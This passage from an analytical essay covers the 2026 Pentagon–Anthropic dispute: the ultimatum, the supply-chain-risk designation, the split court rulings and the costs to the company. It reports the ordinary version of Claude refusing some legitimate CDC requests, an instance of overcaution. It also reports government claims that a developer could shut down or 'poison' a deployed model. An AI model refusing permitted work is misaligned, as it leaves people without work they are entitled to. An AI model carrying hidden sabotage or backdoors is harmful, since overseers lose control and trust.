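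Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from certain federal contracts on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy while the second implied that the government needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

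### The orders and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic went far beyond the department's own spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and Anthropic depends on such companies for computing power and access to customers. If they had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost much of its capacity to run Claude for anyone.

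The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, by which time Hegseth had already announced the result. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum, called the risk Anthropic posed to national security unacceptable. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

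### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the country fights, and that a supplier with a veto takes part of that decision away from them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

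This argument is most persuasive in an emergency, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company for permission when it needed an exception to one of the bans.

Anthropic replied that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It was describing the limits of its own product, and the department could buy a different one. I think both positions are reasonable up to a point, because a buyer can reject a supplier's conditions and a supplier can refuse to sell without them. When neither gives way, the buyer normally uses another supplier, and the department would not have needed a designation to do that.

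The government's best answer is that the department could stop buying Claude and still come to depend on it, because a subcontractor had built it into something else. Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontractors, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memorandum.

Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could "poison" a future model. But the department tests each new model and decides when to install it. Although tests can miss hidden flaws, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

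### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended both February orders and one of the designations on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled them unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Both orders attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and nobody in the department had recorded a security concern until the dispute became public. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that the law behind the designation covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

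The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the department's decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

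A little evidence supports that worry. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests bad faith. But the episode shows that a safeguard designed for the public can get in the way of a government's legitimate work.

| Measure | What it barred | Position in early December 2026 |
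|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency | Agencies may not carry it out, under Lin's ruling |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful, under Lin's ruling; the government concedes that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under a defence purchasing law (section 3252) | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Unlawful, under Lin's ruling |
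| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Claude in the department's systems and in contractors' work for it | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The two rulings concern different laws, so Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not remove the label in the last row. On retaliation, though, the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

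The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal the August ruling too, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

The Pentagon still appears to be applying the surviving label. A senior official reaffirmed the blacklist a week after Lin's ruling, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). It is less clear how much business the department has ended. Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

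Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin's leaves it free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. A future secretary who dislikes a developer's restrictions can therefore still refuse to buy from it, and under the D.C. Circuit's decision can probably exclude it from contractors' military work too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complains that the decision widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief in the case on Anthropic's side.)

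### What the threat was worth

The contract itself gave the Pentagon very little leverage. It ran for two years and was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate of sales in the first half of 2026. Even if the department was certain to cancel, p × L could not exceed that amount.

The blacklist was much more serious. Lin cites Anthropic's estimate that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. If that means $3 billion, Hegseth made the possible loss 30 times larger by extending his threat from the department's own purchases to everyone else's.

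If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that Hegseth would impose the blacklist and the courts would let it stand, its expected loss from refusing was $1.2 billion. Complying would have cost almost nothing directly, since Anthropic only had to change the wording of a contract. A company that counted only direct costs would have complied even if only the $100 million had been at stake.

If the test p × L > C explains the refusal at all, C must therefore have included something else. Researchers might have resigned, and customers who valued Anthropic's caution might have left. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose. The test can't distinguish a company that values its reputation at more than $1.2 billion from one whose leaders refused on principle.

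It is also unclear what Anthropic would have gained by complying. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the blacklist. I doubt that Anthropic thought in February that complying would be useless, because Hegseth's ultimatum clearly offered a way out and Michael was still negotiating a week later. The government's lawyers may have made their argument more to help their case.

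Carrying out the threat was also disruptive for the Pentagon, which should have made the threat less credible. The Pentagon was relying on a single AI supplier, and the military used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran, according to TechSpot. Hegseth acted anyway, but gave the department up to six months to replace Claude. Michael said in May that the department would "never again" depend on one supplier, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. If it keeps to that, the next such threat will be less disruptive to carry out, and developers will have more reason to believe it.

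### Effects on sales

Most of the reported loss is a forecast. Anthropic claimed that the designation led to hundreds of millions of dollars in cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts, according to TechSpot, and billions in lost business, according to Defense News. In Lin's ruling, the larger figure is an estimate of what would happen if the measures stayed in force, and most of them did not.

The ruling describes one specific loss, in which a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. This evidence all comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to show the court a large loss, and nobody appears to have measured the effect independently.

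If "hundreds of millions" means $500 million, that is about 1.5% of the roughly $33 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The government cited the company's growth as evidence that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the measures. But the designation under the 2018 law was in force throughout, and sales still grew, though they might have grown faster without it. Investors also bought Anthropic's shares in November with that designation in place.

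Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. In April, the company briefed officials on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Agencies that want a developer's newest model are in a weak position to threaten to stop buying from that developer.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. TechSpot reported that court documents showed OpenAI and other rivals were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the federal government.

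The January memorandum requires "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, so OpenAI and any other developer that has signed since then have presumably accepted them in some form. OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information published. He runs OpenAI's closest competitor and had just lost the work, so his remark is weak evidence of what the safety layer does. Some OpenAI and Google employees objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and filed a brief supporting the company.

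The Pentagon couldn't persuade Anthropic to drop the last two bans (what Hirschman calls "voice"), but it could take its business to companies willing to negotiate on other terms ("exit"). A developer's refusal protects the public from a use of AI only if its rivals also refuse or their models are less suited to that use.

The Pentagon put more of Anthropic's business at risk than any other known attempt to use purchasing power on a frontier developer has done. It wanted fewer restrictions, and Anthropic never agreed to remove the last two. This is only one case, and the demand contradicted what Anthropic's leaders had said publicly for years. The same pressure might well succeed if a government asked Anthropic for four weeks of outside testing, because that request would not conflict with those statements.

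### Compulsion without a contract

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). TechSpot identifies the models as Fable and Mythos and links the shutdown to security concerns. Anthropic and the government reached an agreement that month, separate from the lawsuits, and the models returned on 1 July.

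A company that rejects a buyer's terms loses the sale, while one that breaks export controls risks prosecution. The controls also cut off every customer's access to the models, whereas the Pentagon's terms would have applied only to use by the Pentagon and its contractors.

Lin similarly distinguished the government's powers as a customer from its powers as a sovereign. In her view, the government acts as a customer when it ends a contract, but as a sovereign when it orders other companies to boycott a supplier, so such an order has to meet a stricter constitutional standard. Hegseth's threat was large because it relied on the government's power over other companies, and the government's lawyers could not defend that part.

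Anthropic withdrew two leading models for almost three weeks to comply with export controls, but refused to change the wording of a contract for the Pentagon. The withdrawal very probably lost it more sales than the contract change would have.
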